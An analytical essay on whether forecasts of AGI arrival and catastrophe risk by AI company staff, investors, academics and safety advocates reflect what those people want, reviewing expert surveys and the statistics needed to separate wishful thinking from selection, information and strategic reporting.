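# Do AI Stakeholders' Forecasts Track the Outcomes They Want?

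## What does it mean for an AI forecast to track a wish?

Researchers, company leaders, investors and campaigners regularly publish forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. They estimate when it will arrive and how likely it is to end in catastrophe, and governments and funders use these forecasts to plan. Nearly everyone who makes them stands to gain or lose from how AI develops, so the forecasts may reflect what people want to happen rather than what the evidence supports.

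Two forecasters show why it is hard to tell whether a forecast tracks a wish just by knowing what the forecaster wants. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded. In September 2025 he confirmed that the company still expected something like "powerful AI" by early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Anthropic uses the phrase to mean systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. After the company's stock market debut in November 2026, each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion, according to Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which writes AI scenarios and worries about losing control of AI. In a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*,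 his median date for the full automation of AI research and development was the end of 2028. He wants a much slower course, and his group's plan has the United States and China agree to hold back so that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives around 2040.

Clark and Kokotajlo both expect enormous change soon, but only Clark has billions at stake. If Clark's shares explain his predicted date, something else must explain Kokotajlo's, and that explanation may also fit Clark. Working on safety doesn't determine a person's forecast either. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, published an estimate of only about 6% for powerful AI by early 2027.

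### The terms

A timeline forecast is a date, or a probability by a date, for a stated level of AI capability. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked and revised, gives both figures. Since the change in wording shifted the median by 69 years, comparing two groups' forecasts means little unless both groups answered the same question.

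A risk forecast, informally called "p(doom)", is a probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

Desirability bias, or wishful thinking, is judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. The opposite mistake is judging an outcome too likely because one dreads it. A person who wants AGI soon and expects it soon is free of desirability bias if they would expect the same without the wish. A biased forecast can still come true. Some errors that look like wishful thinking come instead from the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which could lead AGI builders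 to forecast early dates whether or not they want AGI.

A stakeholder is a forecaster whose income, status, work or values depend on how AI develops. This includes far more people than the staff of AI companies.

### Five explanations

Suppose that people who want AGI soon also tend to expect it soon. At least five things could produce the link.

- Desire: the wish itself raises the probability a person assigns. An engineer moved by the prospect of faster science and cures for major diseases, which Anthropic holds out to investors, might go easy on weak evidence that AGI is near.
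- Selection: people who already hold a belief are more likely to enter, or stay in, a job or a survey sample. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, suggested in Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, that people who think highly of present techniques are likelier to join the companies betting on them.
- Information advantage: some forecasters know relevant facts that others lack. Christopher Kirchhoff, a former Pentagon official on a fellowship at Anthropic in 2024, saw an employee show colleagues an early demonstration of AI buying a sweatshirt online without human help, Weinberg reports.
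- Strategic reporting: a person states a forecast that differs from their belief because the statement brings a benefit. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies have made big investments that "have to pay off", and that their talk of danger makes others dependent on them.
- Reverse causation: the forecast shapes the preference. In his newsletter, Import AI (2025), Clark observed that someone who believes AGI is close and dangerous might want compulsory outside testing of models before release, a measure he calls extremely costly.

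More than one of these explanations can apply to the same forecast. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and declared that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* says he had been at Anthropic for four months and his shares needed six to vest. A wish to raise the share price is therefore a poor explanation of his forecast, but working inside two laboratories may have given him information that outsiders lack. He left because of his fear, and every such departure leaves a calmer workforce for the next survey to sample. He also suggested that a temporary pause on improving models might be necessary, and this preference plausibly grew out of his forecast. His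 announcement drew more than 125 million views, and that attention is a kind of reward, whatever his reasons for posting it.

Coxon said that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press and express fear in private, according to International Business Times. His testimony also complicates the usual story about hype, including Kersting's suspicion that they exaggerate the danger. Neither man compared what executives believe with what they say, so both claims remain informed suspicions.

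### Who has what at stake

The financial stake is easiest to see for company staff. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held a reported $232 billion in equity at the time of the listing, or about $44 million each on average, though early hires hold far more than late ones (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). Staff other than the founders may sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and up to 35% more after the company's annual results, so more than half of each holding still depends on the share price after that (Khaleej Times, 2026, *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires*). Outside investors now share this exposure, having bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion worth (Anthropic, 2026).

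Other groups have stakes that no prospectus lists. This table lists what each group typically wants, inferred from people's pay, work and public statements, though individuals will differ.

| Stakeholder | Outcome typically wanted | Forecast that helps income or status | Forecast expected under desirability bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Capable AI soon, and under control | Early AGI, with dangers their employer can manage | Early AGI, low risk |
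| Investors | Large returns before the capital runs short | Early AGI, low risk | Early AGI, low risk |
| Academic researchers | Success for their own line of research | Late AGI if they work on rival methods; serious harm if they study harms | Early success for their own methods, low risk |
| Safety advocates | No catastrophe, and usually a later AGI | Early AGI, high risk | Late AGI, low risk |
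| Prominent sceptics | To be proved right; for some, AGI by another route | Late AGI, low risk of extinction | Late AGI if being right matters most; earlier if they want AGI itself |

For investors the last two columns agree, so hope and calculation explain an early date equally well. For safety advocates the columns conflict. Advocates dread catastrophe, so wishful thinking about the fate of the world should lower their risk forecasts. But a high risk forecast makes their work look important and supports the case for funding it. The simplest form of wishful thinking is therefore a poor explanation for advocates' high odds of catastrophe, though either career interest or honest alarm could explain them.

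People want several things at once, which the table doesn't show. An advocate may want humanity to be safe and also want to have spent ten years on a problem that mattered, and the second desire pulls the risk forecast up. If analysts can choose which desire counts after seeing the forecast, they can attribute any forecast to desirability bias. A serious test requires specifying the desire beforehand, preferably by asking people what they want instead of guessing from their job titles.

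Sceptics and academics also have stakes in their forecasts. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP in early 2025 that "just scaling up" large language models would not produce human-level AI, as Barfield reported. He was also promoting an alternative design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, and doubts about language models help the case for it. But he is trying to build human-level AI, and wanting to succeed would pull his forecast earlier. In 2024 he said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later possibilities, according to Sarma and colleagues. Nobody can tell from that estimate which interest is stronger.

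More than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence also thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI, Barfield notes. Academics have interests of their own, however. They compete for grants and students with the companies whose methods they were judging, and their field has reason to avoid sounding excitable after earlier collapses in funding. A scholar who studies the harms of AI also has some interest in those harms being large. Incentive arguments like these can be made against opposing sides, since companies profit from playing danger down and safety groups from playing it up. They establish that a motive exists, but not that it influenced the forecast.

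Company staff do not all want the same thing, so working at an AI company is a crude proxy for wanting AGI as soon as possible. On the day of Anthropic's IPO, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, in a statement quoted by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO*. The promise may be sincere, good public relations, or both.

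### Why a correlation leaves the question open

A little algebra shows the difficulty. Take the probability that a person reports for AGI by 2030, and call it R. Let W be how much the person wants AGI by then, and B the probability they would hold if the wish had no effect on them. Let S be whatever they add or subtract for the benefit of an audience. If each unit of wanting shifts belief by an amount b, then

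R = B + bW + S

and across a group of forecasters

Cov(W, R) = b·Var(W) + Cov(W, B) + Cov(W, S).

Here Cov, the covariance, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and Var(W) is the spread of wishes in the group. A survey that asks people what they want and what they expect supplies the left-hand side. On the right, b is desirability bias. Selection contributes to Cov(W, B), because people with a high B take jobs that give them a reason to want AGI. An information advantage also contributes to that term if the staff who hold shares also see unreleased results, as does reverse causation, in which B changes W. Strategic reporting appears in Cov(W, S). The survey therefore can't determine b, Cov(W, B) and Cov(W, S) separately, because it supplies only one number.

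The sum can also hide a real bias. Kokotajlo wants delay largely because he expects AI to advance fast. In a sample with many people like him, Cov(W, B) is negative, which could cancel the bias and leave no visible correlation, even if everyone shifted their forecast date towards the one they hoped for. Experimenters can remove Cov(W, B) by assigning stakes at random, but this isn't possible in a survey of people who chose their own careers.

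Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, met this problem when comparing forecasts by people working specifically on AGI with those of other AI researchers. She used public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation. For predictions made since 2000, the two groups' medians were eighteen years apart, and about 85% of the AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than the median AI researcher did. Grace then considered how each explanation would affect the distribution of predictions. The planning fallacy might shorten all the AGI group's waiting times by the same fraction. If optimists were more likely to enter the field, the AGI group would resemble the part of the wider AI group with the earliest predictions. Expertise might produce a narrower band of dates, or rule out some dates that less informed people predict.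 She concluded that all of these would give fairly similar graphs and that all roughly fitted the data. The sample was also small. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* counts 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers in that period, and the colleague who sorted people into groups probably already knew some of their predictions.

More data of the same sort would not have fixed the comparison, because the people with information about AI also tend to have a financial stake in it. Sarma and colleagues point out that much of the evidence on how far AI is speeding up AI research comes from staff at the leading laboratories, who have an incentive to emphasize the speedup, while the internal productivity records that could be used to check their claims are proprietary.

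### Why timelines and risk need separate treatment

Writers on this subject, including Grace and AI Impacts, often call an early date "optimistic". The word becomes confusing when forecasts also cover risk. Kokotajlo predicts early dates but thinks loss of control is more likely than not under present racing conditions, so he counts as an optimist on timing and a pessimist on risk. Kersting thinks machines will take "a long time, if ever" to match human intelligence, and worries more about discrimination by existing systems. Averaging a person's answers into one score for enthusiasm about AI would hide the contrast between their timing and risk forecasts. That contrast matters most because desirability bias in someone who wants safe AGI soon should make their predicted date earlier and their risk estimate lower.

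The two forecasts are also mathematically linked. Leaving aside catastrophes caused by weaker systems, the chance of an AI catastrophe by some year is the chance that AGI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe by then if it does. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance within ten years, and catastrophe a 20% chance in that case, has a p(doom) of 10% for the decade. Someone who says 25% and 40% has the same p(doom) but disagrees about both how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be. If the first person raises the chance of AGI to 80%, their p(doom) rises to 16%, even though they think AGI would be just as dangerous as before.

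Even the second factor may depend on timing. 80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if something like his group's slowdown happens. He puts the chance of losing control at more than 50% if the race goes on. Catastrophe and loss of control are different events, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they show how a belief about speed can lead someone to expect more danger and then to want delay. A finding that company staff give earlier dates than academics therefore does not show that the staff underrate the danger, and researchers studying p(doom) have to ask about arrival dates before they can infer much about respondents' hopes or fears.

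## Do forecasters who would welcome AI expect more of it, or expect it sooner?

To see whether forecasts follow wishes, a researcher needs to know both what a person wants and what that person expects. Surveys of AI experts nearly always ask what they expect but not what they want. A few researchers have worked around this. Some guessed the strength of a forecaster's wish from their age, others asked people how they would feel about a development if it happened, and one asked experts directly when they would like AGI to be built.

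### The wish to live long enough

The oldest test concerns people's wish to avoid death. If advanced AI could halt ageing or copy a person's mind into a computer, someone with ten years to live would need it sooner than someone with forty. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed that favourable predictions about future technology tend to fall on the latest date that is still within the predictor's lifetime. He named this the Maes–Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau.

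The evidence that inspired the Maes-Garreau law is little more than an anecdote. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* recounts that Maes gathered everyone she could find who had publicly predicted mind uploading, and compared each predicted date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. The years matched for all of them. But this is Kelly's account of what the roboticist Rodney Brooks told him about Maes's work, and Kelly says nobody kept the data. We don't know how many people she found or how close a match had to be. Kelly also ran a small search for predictions of the singularity, a point at which technology changes almost everything very fast, and found that many people expected it within their lifetimes. That is a much weaker claim, since anyone who expects the singularity soon will also expect to live to see it.

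*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used better data. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched the literature back to 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the 50% year if the predictor gave one. If someone predicted only superintelligence, or only something short of human level, he used their date unadjusted.

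Life expectancy could be estimated for some of the predictors, which gave the number of years between the predicted arrival of AI and the predictor's expected death. If the law held, most of these gaps would be close to zero. Armstrong (2012) reported in a blog post, *AI timeline predictions*, that 6 of 37 predictions (16%) fell within five years of the expected death, in either direction. In their paper, Armstrong and Sotala counted 12 of 55 (22%) and concluded that the law was false in their data.

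They didn't work out how many near misses chance would produce, but a rough figure is easy to get. Their plot covers thirty years on either side of the expected death. If the gaps were spread evenly over those sixty years, a ten-year window would catch about 17% of them, or nine predictions out of 55. They found twelve, and a difference of three is well within what luck would produce. (Some of the 55 may lie outside the sixty years, in which case the chance figure should be a little lower.)

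AI Impacts checked the law in a simpler way, using a later version of the same collection. If everyone predicted AI for the year of their own death, older people would predict shorter waits, and the correlation between age and predicted waiting time would be close to −1. The correlation was −0.017, so age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in waiting times. AI Impacts gives no sample size, but if it was near 55, the check could easily have missed a true correlation of −0.2. AI Impacts allows that something else may also have masked the effect. For example, older researchers remember more failed predictions, which could make them more cautious.

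So the law looks false, or at least weak, for human-level AI. AI Impacts also counts this result as evidence that wishful thinking doesn't strongly influence AI predictions in general. That conclusion goes too far, for several reasons.

Most of these forecasters may have had no reason to let their hopes change their predictions. Of the 62 expert predictions in the collection, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away. A forty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years expects to be alive for it, so the fear of death gives them no reason to change the date. The law can only affect people whose unbiased estimate falls a little after they expect to die, and there may have been few of them.

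AI Impacts itself also points out that uploading might save a person from death fairly directly, while human-level AI wouldn't, at least not without a good deal of further work. Maes's lost result and Armstrong and Sotala's null result could therefore both be right.

But the test's main weakness is that it uses age as a stand-in for the strength of a wish, and most wishes about AI have little to do with age. A student of 25 and a professor of 60 may be equally keen to see their field reach its goal. If that keenness made everyone in the field name a date five years too early, the correlation between age and waiting time would still be zero. The test would also miss a similar bias from wanting money or wanting to be proved right. The null result is evidence only against bias from the wish to be rescued from death.

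It also comes from an unrepresentative sample. One commenter on Armstrong's post observed that people are more likely to think AI timelines are worth discussing in public if they expect AI soon. Someone who expected AI long after their death had less reason to publish a date, and so was less likely to be included in the collection.

Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern in the dates. Predictions clustered between about 15 and 25 years ahead, whenever people made them. One popular explanation is that a date twenty years off makes a researcher's work sound relevant, and nobody can show that it was wrong until the researcher has nearly retired. Self-interest would then shape the forecast without any wish for AI. However, the non-experts in the collection (journalists, writers and other amateurs) had no research careers to protect, and 13 of their 33 predictions fell in the 16–25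 year range (39%, against 34% for experts). The similarity also weakens the idea that building AI makes people expect it sooner, although amateurs who choose to write about AI may want it just as much as the people building it.

### Liking AI's futures and expecting them

Asking people what they would like is better than inferring it from their age. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, which surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from 71 short descriptions of AI in ten years' time. Some scenarios were pleasant ("improves our health"), some grim ("destroys humanity") and some odd ("is humorous").

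This section uses two of the ratings, likelihood and value. For likelihood, people judged whether the development would occur within the next ten years, on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen". For value, they rated the development from negative to positive, assuming it came true. The team converted both scales to run from −100% to +100%.

The value rating reflects what people want more closely than their job title does, though not exactly, since a person can think it good for AI to control food production without caring much whether it ever does. Because people rate a development on the assumption that it happens, they can say whether they like it without first deciding whether to expect it.

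To recruit experts, the team wrote to about 450 researchers, starting with their own academic contacts, and asked them to pass the invitation on. They kept answers from 119 people, 77 of them in Germany. Half of the 119 had five years' experience or less, and 11 claimed only basic knowledge of AI. These are academics, many of them junior, so the results can't be taken to describe company staff who own shares.

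On average, the experts thought the scenarios more likely than the public did (25.2% against 12.7%) and disliked them less (−4.0% against −19.7%). That fits the idea that people expect what they like, but it is weak evidence because the two groups differ in so many other ways. Comparisons within each group are more useful. Brauner and colleagues report two kinds, which are easy to confuse.

| Correlation between likelihood and value | Academic AI experts | German public |
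|---|---|---|
| Across people (each person's average over the scenarios they rated) | 0.393 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.54) | 0.039 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Across scenarios (each scenario's average over the people who rated it) | 0.272 (0.04 to 0.48) | 0.054 (−0.18 to 0.28) |

Take the first row. Experts who liked AI's futures more also tended to expect more of them. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two ratings have in common, which is about 15% for experts and 0.15% for the public. Brauner and colleagues don't test whether the two correlations differ, but the standard method needs only the numbers in the table. It converts each correlation r into

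z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

which gives 0.415 for the experts and 0.039 for the public. The difference is 0.376. Its standard error is √(1/116 + 1/1097), or 0.098, since each group contributes one over its size minus three. The difference is therefore almost four standard errors, and chance would produce one that large about once in eight thousand tries. That assumes random samples, and the experts weren't one. But the gap between the groups is too big to dismiss as noise.

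What could produce it? It helps to write down how one person might arrive at one rating. Let L be the likelihood that person i gives to scenario j, and V the value that the same person gives it. Then

L(i, j) = a(i) + c(j) + b·V(i, j) + noise.

Here a(i) is how much person i expects of AI in general, c(j) is how plausible scenario j looks to everyone, and b is desirability bias, as before. Neither correlation isolates b, because the one across people also reflects any tendency for people with a high a(i) to like AI, and the one across scenarios also reflects any tendency for plausible scenarios to be pleasant.

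This is clearest in the scenario figures, where experts as a group rated the scenarios they liked as somewhat likelier, though the correlation of 0.272 is only just statistically significant. Some correlation would be expected even from unbiased forecasters, because companies and universities try to build things that people want. The experts rated medical diagnosis by AI at 79.0% for likelihood and 60.5% for value, and since plenty of researchers are working on it, both ratings are reasonable. But the scenario they rated likeliest, misuse by criminals at 90.5%, was also the one they liked least, at −92.1%.

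A correlation across scenarios doesn't imply one across people, or the reverse. Experts could all agree exactly on which scenarios were likely and which were desirable, producing a strong correlation across scenarios, while those most positive about AI expected no more of it than those most negative. The scenario-level pattern can affect the person-level correlation here because each person saw only 15 scenarios, and an expert who happened to draw likely, desirable ones would have high averages on both scales. This effect seems small, however. The experts' scenario averages have a standard deviation of about 39 points on each scale, so the random draw moves a person's average by about 9 points, while the paper's significance tests imply that people's averages differ by 30 points or more. On those figures, the draw contributes well under a tenth of the experts' person-level correlation.

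Several things could explain the remaining link, between a(i) and liking AI. The most likely is a belief that AI works. Someone who thinks AI will be good at diagnosis will expect hospitals to use it and approve of its use, while someone who thinks it will make many errors will do neither. This one opinion about the technology affects both ratings, so they can be linked even if what people want has no influence on what they expect.

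Expecting a development could also make people view it more favorably, and the wording of the value question doesn't rule this out. Respondents were told to assume that the development had come true, but they still had to imagine what it would look like, and an expert who is sure that self-flying airliners are coming has probably pictured them landing safely. Over a longer period, people who expect a lot from AI have a reason to enter the field, and may come to like what they work on.

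Some experts may also have answered agreeably, drifting towards the same end of every scale. The median expert finished the survey in 9.5 minutes, which allows less than eight seconds for each of the 75 scenario ratings, so careless answering was possible. In the 2025 paper, the likelihood scale ends at "will happen" and the value scale at "positive", so anyone who drifted to the right would appear both to expect AI and to like it. But the risk scale ends at high risk, so the same people would also rate everything as risky, and risk and value would rise together. Among the experts, value ratings tended to fall as risk ratings rose, with a correlation of −0.418. Drifting therefore can't be the main explanation for the experts' answers, though it may account for some of the 0.393.

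It could matter more for the comparison with the public. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), which analyses only the German sample, lists the value scale in the other order, from positive to negative. If the German form ran that way while the English form for experts ran from negative to positive, drifting to the right would raise the experts' correlation and lower the public's, so the layout would account for part of the difference. The team has posted its survey forms and data publicly, so someone could check this quickly.

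The public's correlation of almost zero seems to combine two opposing relationships. Members of the public who expected more of AI saw more benefit in it (0.143) and also more risk (0.212). Benefit raises the value rating and risk lowers it, so the two nearly cancel. Many Germans who expect a lot from AI seem to think it will have large effects, both good and bad. Among experts, expecting more went with seeing more benefit (0.401) and had no clear link with risk (0.144, with an interval that includes zero). Wishes could still bias some of the public's forecasts, because people who dread AI because they think it is powerful would offset that bias in the overall correlation.

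*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) found the same sort of people in Sweden. The survey asked 1,026 adults which of several AI developments would happen, and grouped them by their patterns of answers. The largest group, 47% of the sample, expected medical breakthroughs and few of the harms. A second group, 42% of the sample, mostly expected the breakthroughs too, but about two-thirds of its members also expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. Wishful thinking would produce the first pattern, but so would a consistent view that AI is useful and manageable. The survey didn't ask what people wanted, so its data can't separate the two explanations. The answers also may not have been careful forecasts, since more people expected uncontrollable superintelligence (33.9%) than expected machines that could do every job as well as a human (28.4%).

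Brauner and colleagues' data could support a much better test than either of the correlations they report. An analyst could take each expert's likelihood rating for a scenario, subtract that expert's average and the scenario's average, do the same for value, and correlate what is left. This would test whether people who like a scenario more than others do also think it likelier than their own outlook would suggest. Subtracting each expert's average would remove most of the effect of the most obvious alternative explanations, a general belief that AI works and a habit of favoring one end of the scale, because both shift all fifteen of a person's ratings. With 119 experts and 15 scenarios, the analysis could use up to 1,785 ratings. It still wouldn't isolate desire, because a person who works on medical AI may both like it and know more about it.

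### When experts would like AGI, and what they believe about it

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked experts when they wanted AGI, which none of these other surveys did. He emailed about 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents could say that we should never build it, build it "eventually, but not soon", build it soon but not as fast as possible, or develop more powerful and general systems as fast as possible.

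This question is directly about preferences, but Field didn't pair it with a proper forecast. He didn't ask anyone for a date, and the closest he came was asking respondents how strongly they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with statements about AGI and its dangers. These are each professional group's average answers to the most relevant statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
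|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Most of the safety researchers wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", and they wanted delay more clearly than any other group. Yet they also rejected the idea that AGI was far away more firmly than anyone else, and were the most likely to think that existing methods could produce it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if their wishes had shaped their views on timing.

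The first statement is a poor measure of timing because it combines how far off AGI is with whether it deserves worry. A person who expects AGI in fifty years and thinks it could kill everyone might strongly disagree with the statement. The second statement avoids that problem, and responses to it show the same pattern, but someone could believe that today's methods can produce AGI without expecting them to do so soon.

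Field gives the share of safety researchers as 9.3%, which would be about ten of the 111 respondents. But the shares he reports for the four career groups exactly match a total of 86 people, which would include eight safety researchers. All nine of the safety researchers' average scores are whole numbers of sevenths (1.86 is 13/7, for instance), which suggests that seven of them answered these questions. In a group that small, one person moving from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" shifts the average by more than half a point. The gap between safety researchers and academics on the first statement is 1.32 points, or about two and a half standard errors if the safety researchers' answers varied as much as everyone else's. The difference is probably real within the sample, but it is weaker evidence about safety researchers in general, since most of the seven came through a single programme,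 the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey.

The industry figures also need correcting. Field writes that industry professionals had varied preferences, "with 36 preferring rapid development", but this was probably meant to be 36%. People in industry made up only 16.3% of the sample, too few to include 36 who preferred rapid development. Their average scores all fit a group of 14, and 5 out of 14 is 36%. If so, five people in industry wanted the most powerful systems as fast as possible. Yet the industry group was the most doubtful that existing methods could produce AGI. Working in industry is not the same as wanting speed, but there is no sign here of a group that expects AGI soon because it wants it soon.

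The pattern reverses for risk. Across the whole sample, people who wanted AGI sooner tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted AGI built rated it 1.8. Field describes the link between preferred timing and views on how serious AI risk is as one of the strongest in his data.

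Desirability bias would produce this correlation, since people who want AGI have a motive to believe that a dangerous AI could be turned off. Reverse causation would produce it too, since people who think nobody could turn off a dangerous AI have reason to want AGI later or never. Field's question asks when we *should* build AGI, which invites respondents to weigh the dangers before they answer, so their answers were almost certain to correlate with their beliefs about danger. To tell whether desire shaped those beliefs, we would need to know what respondents hoped for before they formed a view of the risks.

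Field's survey included an experiment that might have helped show whether preferences follow beliefs. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts to read. Two were warnings about AI, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, one was an older warning about technology in general, and one was a magazine article that didn't discuss catastrophe. If the warnings had made people more worried about risk, asking them again when they wanted AGI would have shown whether their preferences changed too. But opinions barely moved, and Field found no significant differences between the texts. This result leaves open whether beliefs shape preferences or preferences shape beliefs. Each text took less than five minutes to read, which may be too little to change a belief about the end of the world, whatever its basis.

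### Good and soon

AI Impacts ended its page on the lifetime test by suggesting a more direct test, checking whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also think it will come soon. If wanting AI leads people to predict earlier dates, the two beliefs should go together. This test doesn't depend on anyone's age, and it covers every reason a person might have for welcoming AI.

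The data needed to answer this question have existed for years. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked experts when advanced AI would arrive and how it would turn out, and they put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at about one in three. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) asked machine learning researchers about both subjects in 2019, and 11% of those who answered put all their probability on good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). If that group also gave unusually early dates, desire would be a serious possible explanation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covered both subjects in a far larger survey, and 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

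All three surveys report the dates and the outcomes separately. Nobody appears to have published the correlation between them across respondents, though anyone with the individual answers could calculate it with a few lines of code.

Some surveys don't put every question to every respondent, which makes a correlation between answers harder to detect. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), for example, participants received random subsets of the questions, so only some could have answered both of the relevant ones. The correlation may well be small. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 with the usual 80% reliability takes about 190 people who answered both questions, and detecting one of 0.1 takes about 780. A survey of thousands might have enough such people, but one the size of Field's would not.

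The result would also be harder to interpret than AI Impacts' one-sentence proposal suggests. As in the German data, a positive correlation could come from a belief about the technology. A researcher who thinks current methods are basically sound may conclude both that HLMI is near and that it will work as intended. These surveys also ask how good people *expect* HLMI to be, which is itself a forecast. If wishful thinking affects forecasts, it presumably affects that one too, so the test would compare two possibly biased forecasts without a separate measure of what respondents want.

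A correlation of zero would also be inconclusive. Forecasters who think, as Kokotajlo does, that speed itself makes AI more dangerous will link early dates with bad outcomes, and that could hide a bias in everyone's dates. To reduce this problem, a survey could ask each person how good HLMI would be if it came in 2035 and how good it would be if it came in 2075. The difference between the answers would show how much of their pessimism depends on the date, and an analyst could remove that part before checking the rest for wishful thinking.

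## Do people who work at AI companies forecast differently from everyone else?

Surveys often record where AI experts work, which allows a cruder test than asking them what they want. If having a stake in fast progress influences company employees' forecasts, they should on average expect more from AI, and sooner, than other people do. The surveys mostly find small differences, but they count a wide range of people as "industry", only some of whom would get rich if AGI came early.

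### Company staff beside economists and superforecasters

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison, based on the same questions put to five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals from American think tanks and similar organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and most of them once finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

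To find company staff, the team listed the organisations that trained the models using the most computing power, the organisations whose models score best on public leaderboards, and heavily funded AI startups. It then invited randomly chosen research and engineering staff from each. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour.

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all the freelance software jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days. Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would pick each scenario as the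 best match to reality. They also forecast American economic growth under each scenario.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Rapid: middle half of answers | Yearly GDP growth in 2045–2049 if progress is rapid: median (middle half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% | 5–20% | 5.3% (3.1–10.0%) |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 6.7–20% | 3.5% (3.0–4.5%) |
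| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 5–15% | 4.0% (2.6–5.0%) |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 5–25% | 4.5% (3.1–7.0%) |

The first row combines company staff with think-tank researchers, who make up almost half of it. The appendix tables of scenario and growth forecasts also combine the two groups. If company staff expected much more than everyone else and think-tank researchers expected less, the combined forecasts could still be similar to everyone else's.

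On its face, the row gives little evidence that AI experts think rapid progress is especially likely. They put it at 16.1%, 2.1 points above the economists. Judging by the spread of the answers, that gap is about one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. The public gave rapid progress a higher probability than the AI experts did, although most Americans have a much smaller stake in AI than the people building it. But the public's answers may partly reflect a lack of knowledge. People with no idea which scenario to expect might give each a one-third probability, which would raise the figure for whichever scenario informed people think least likely.

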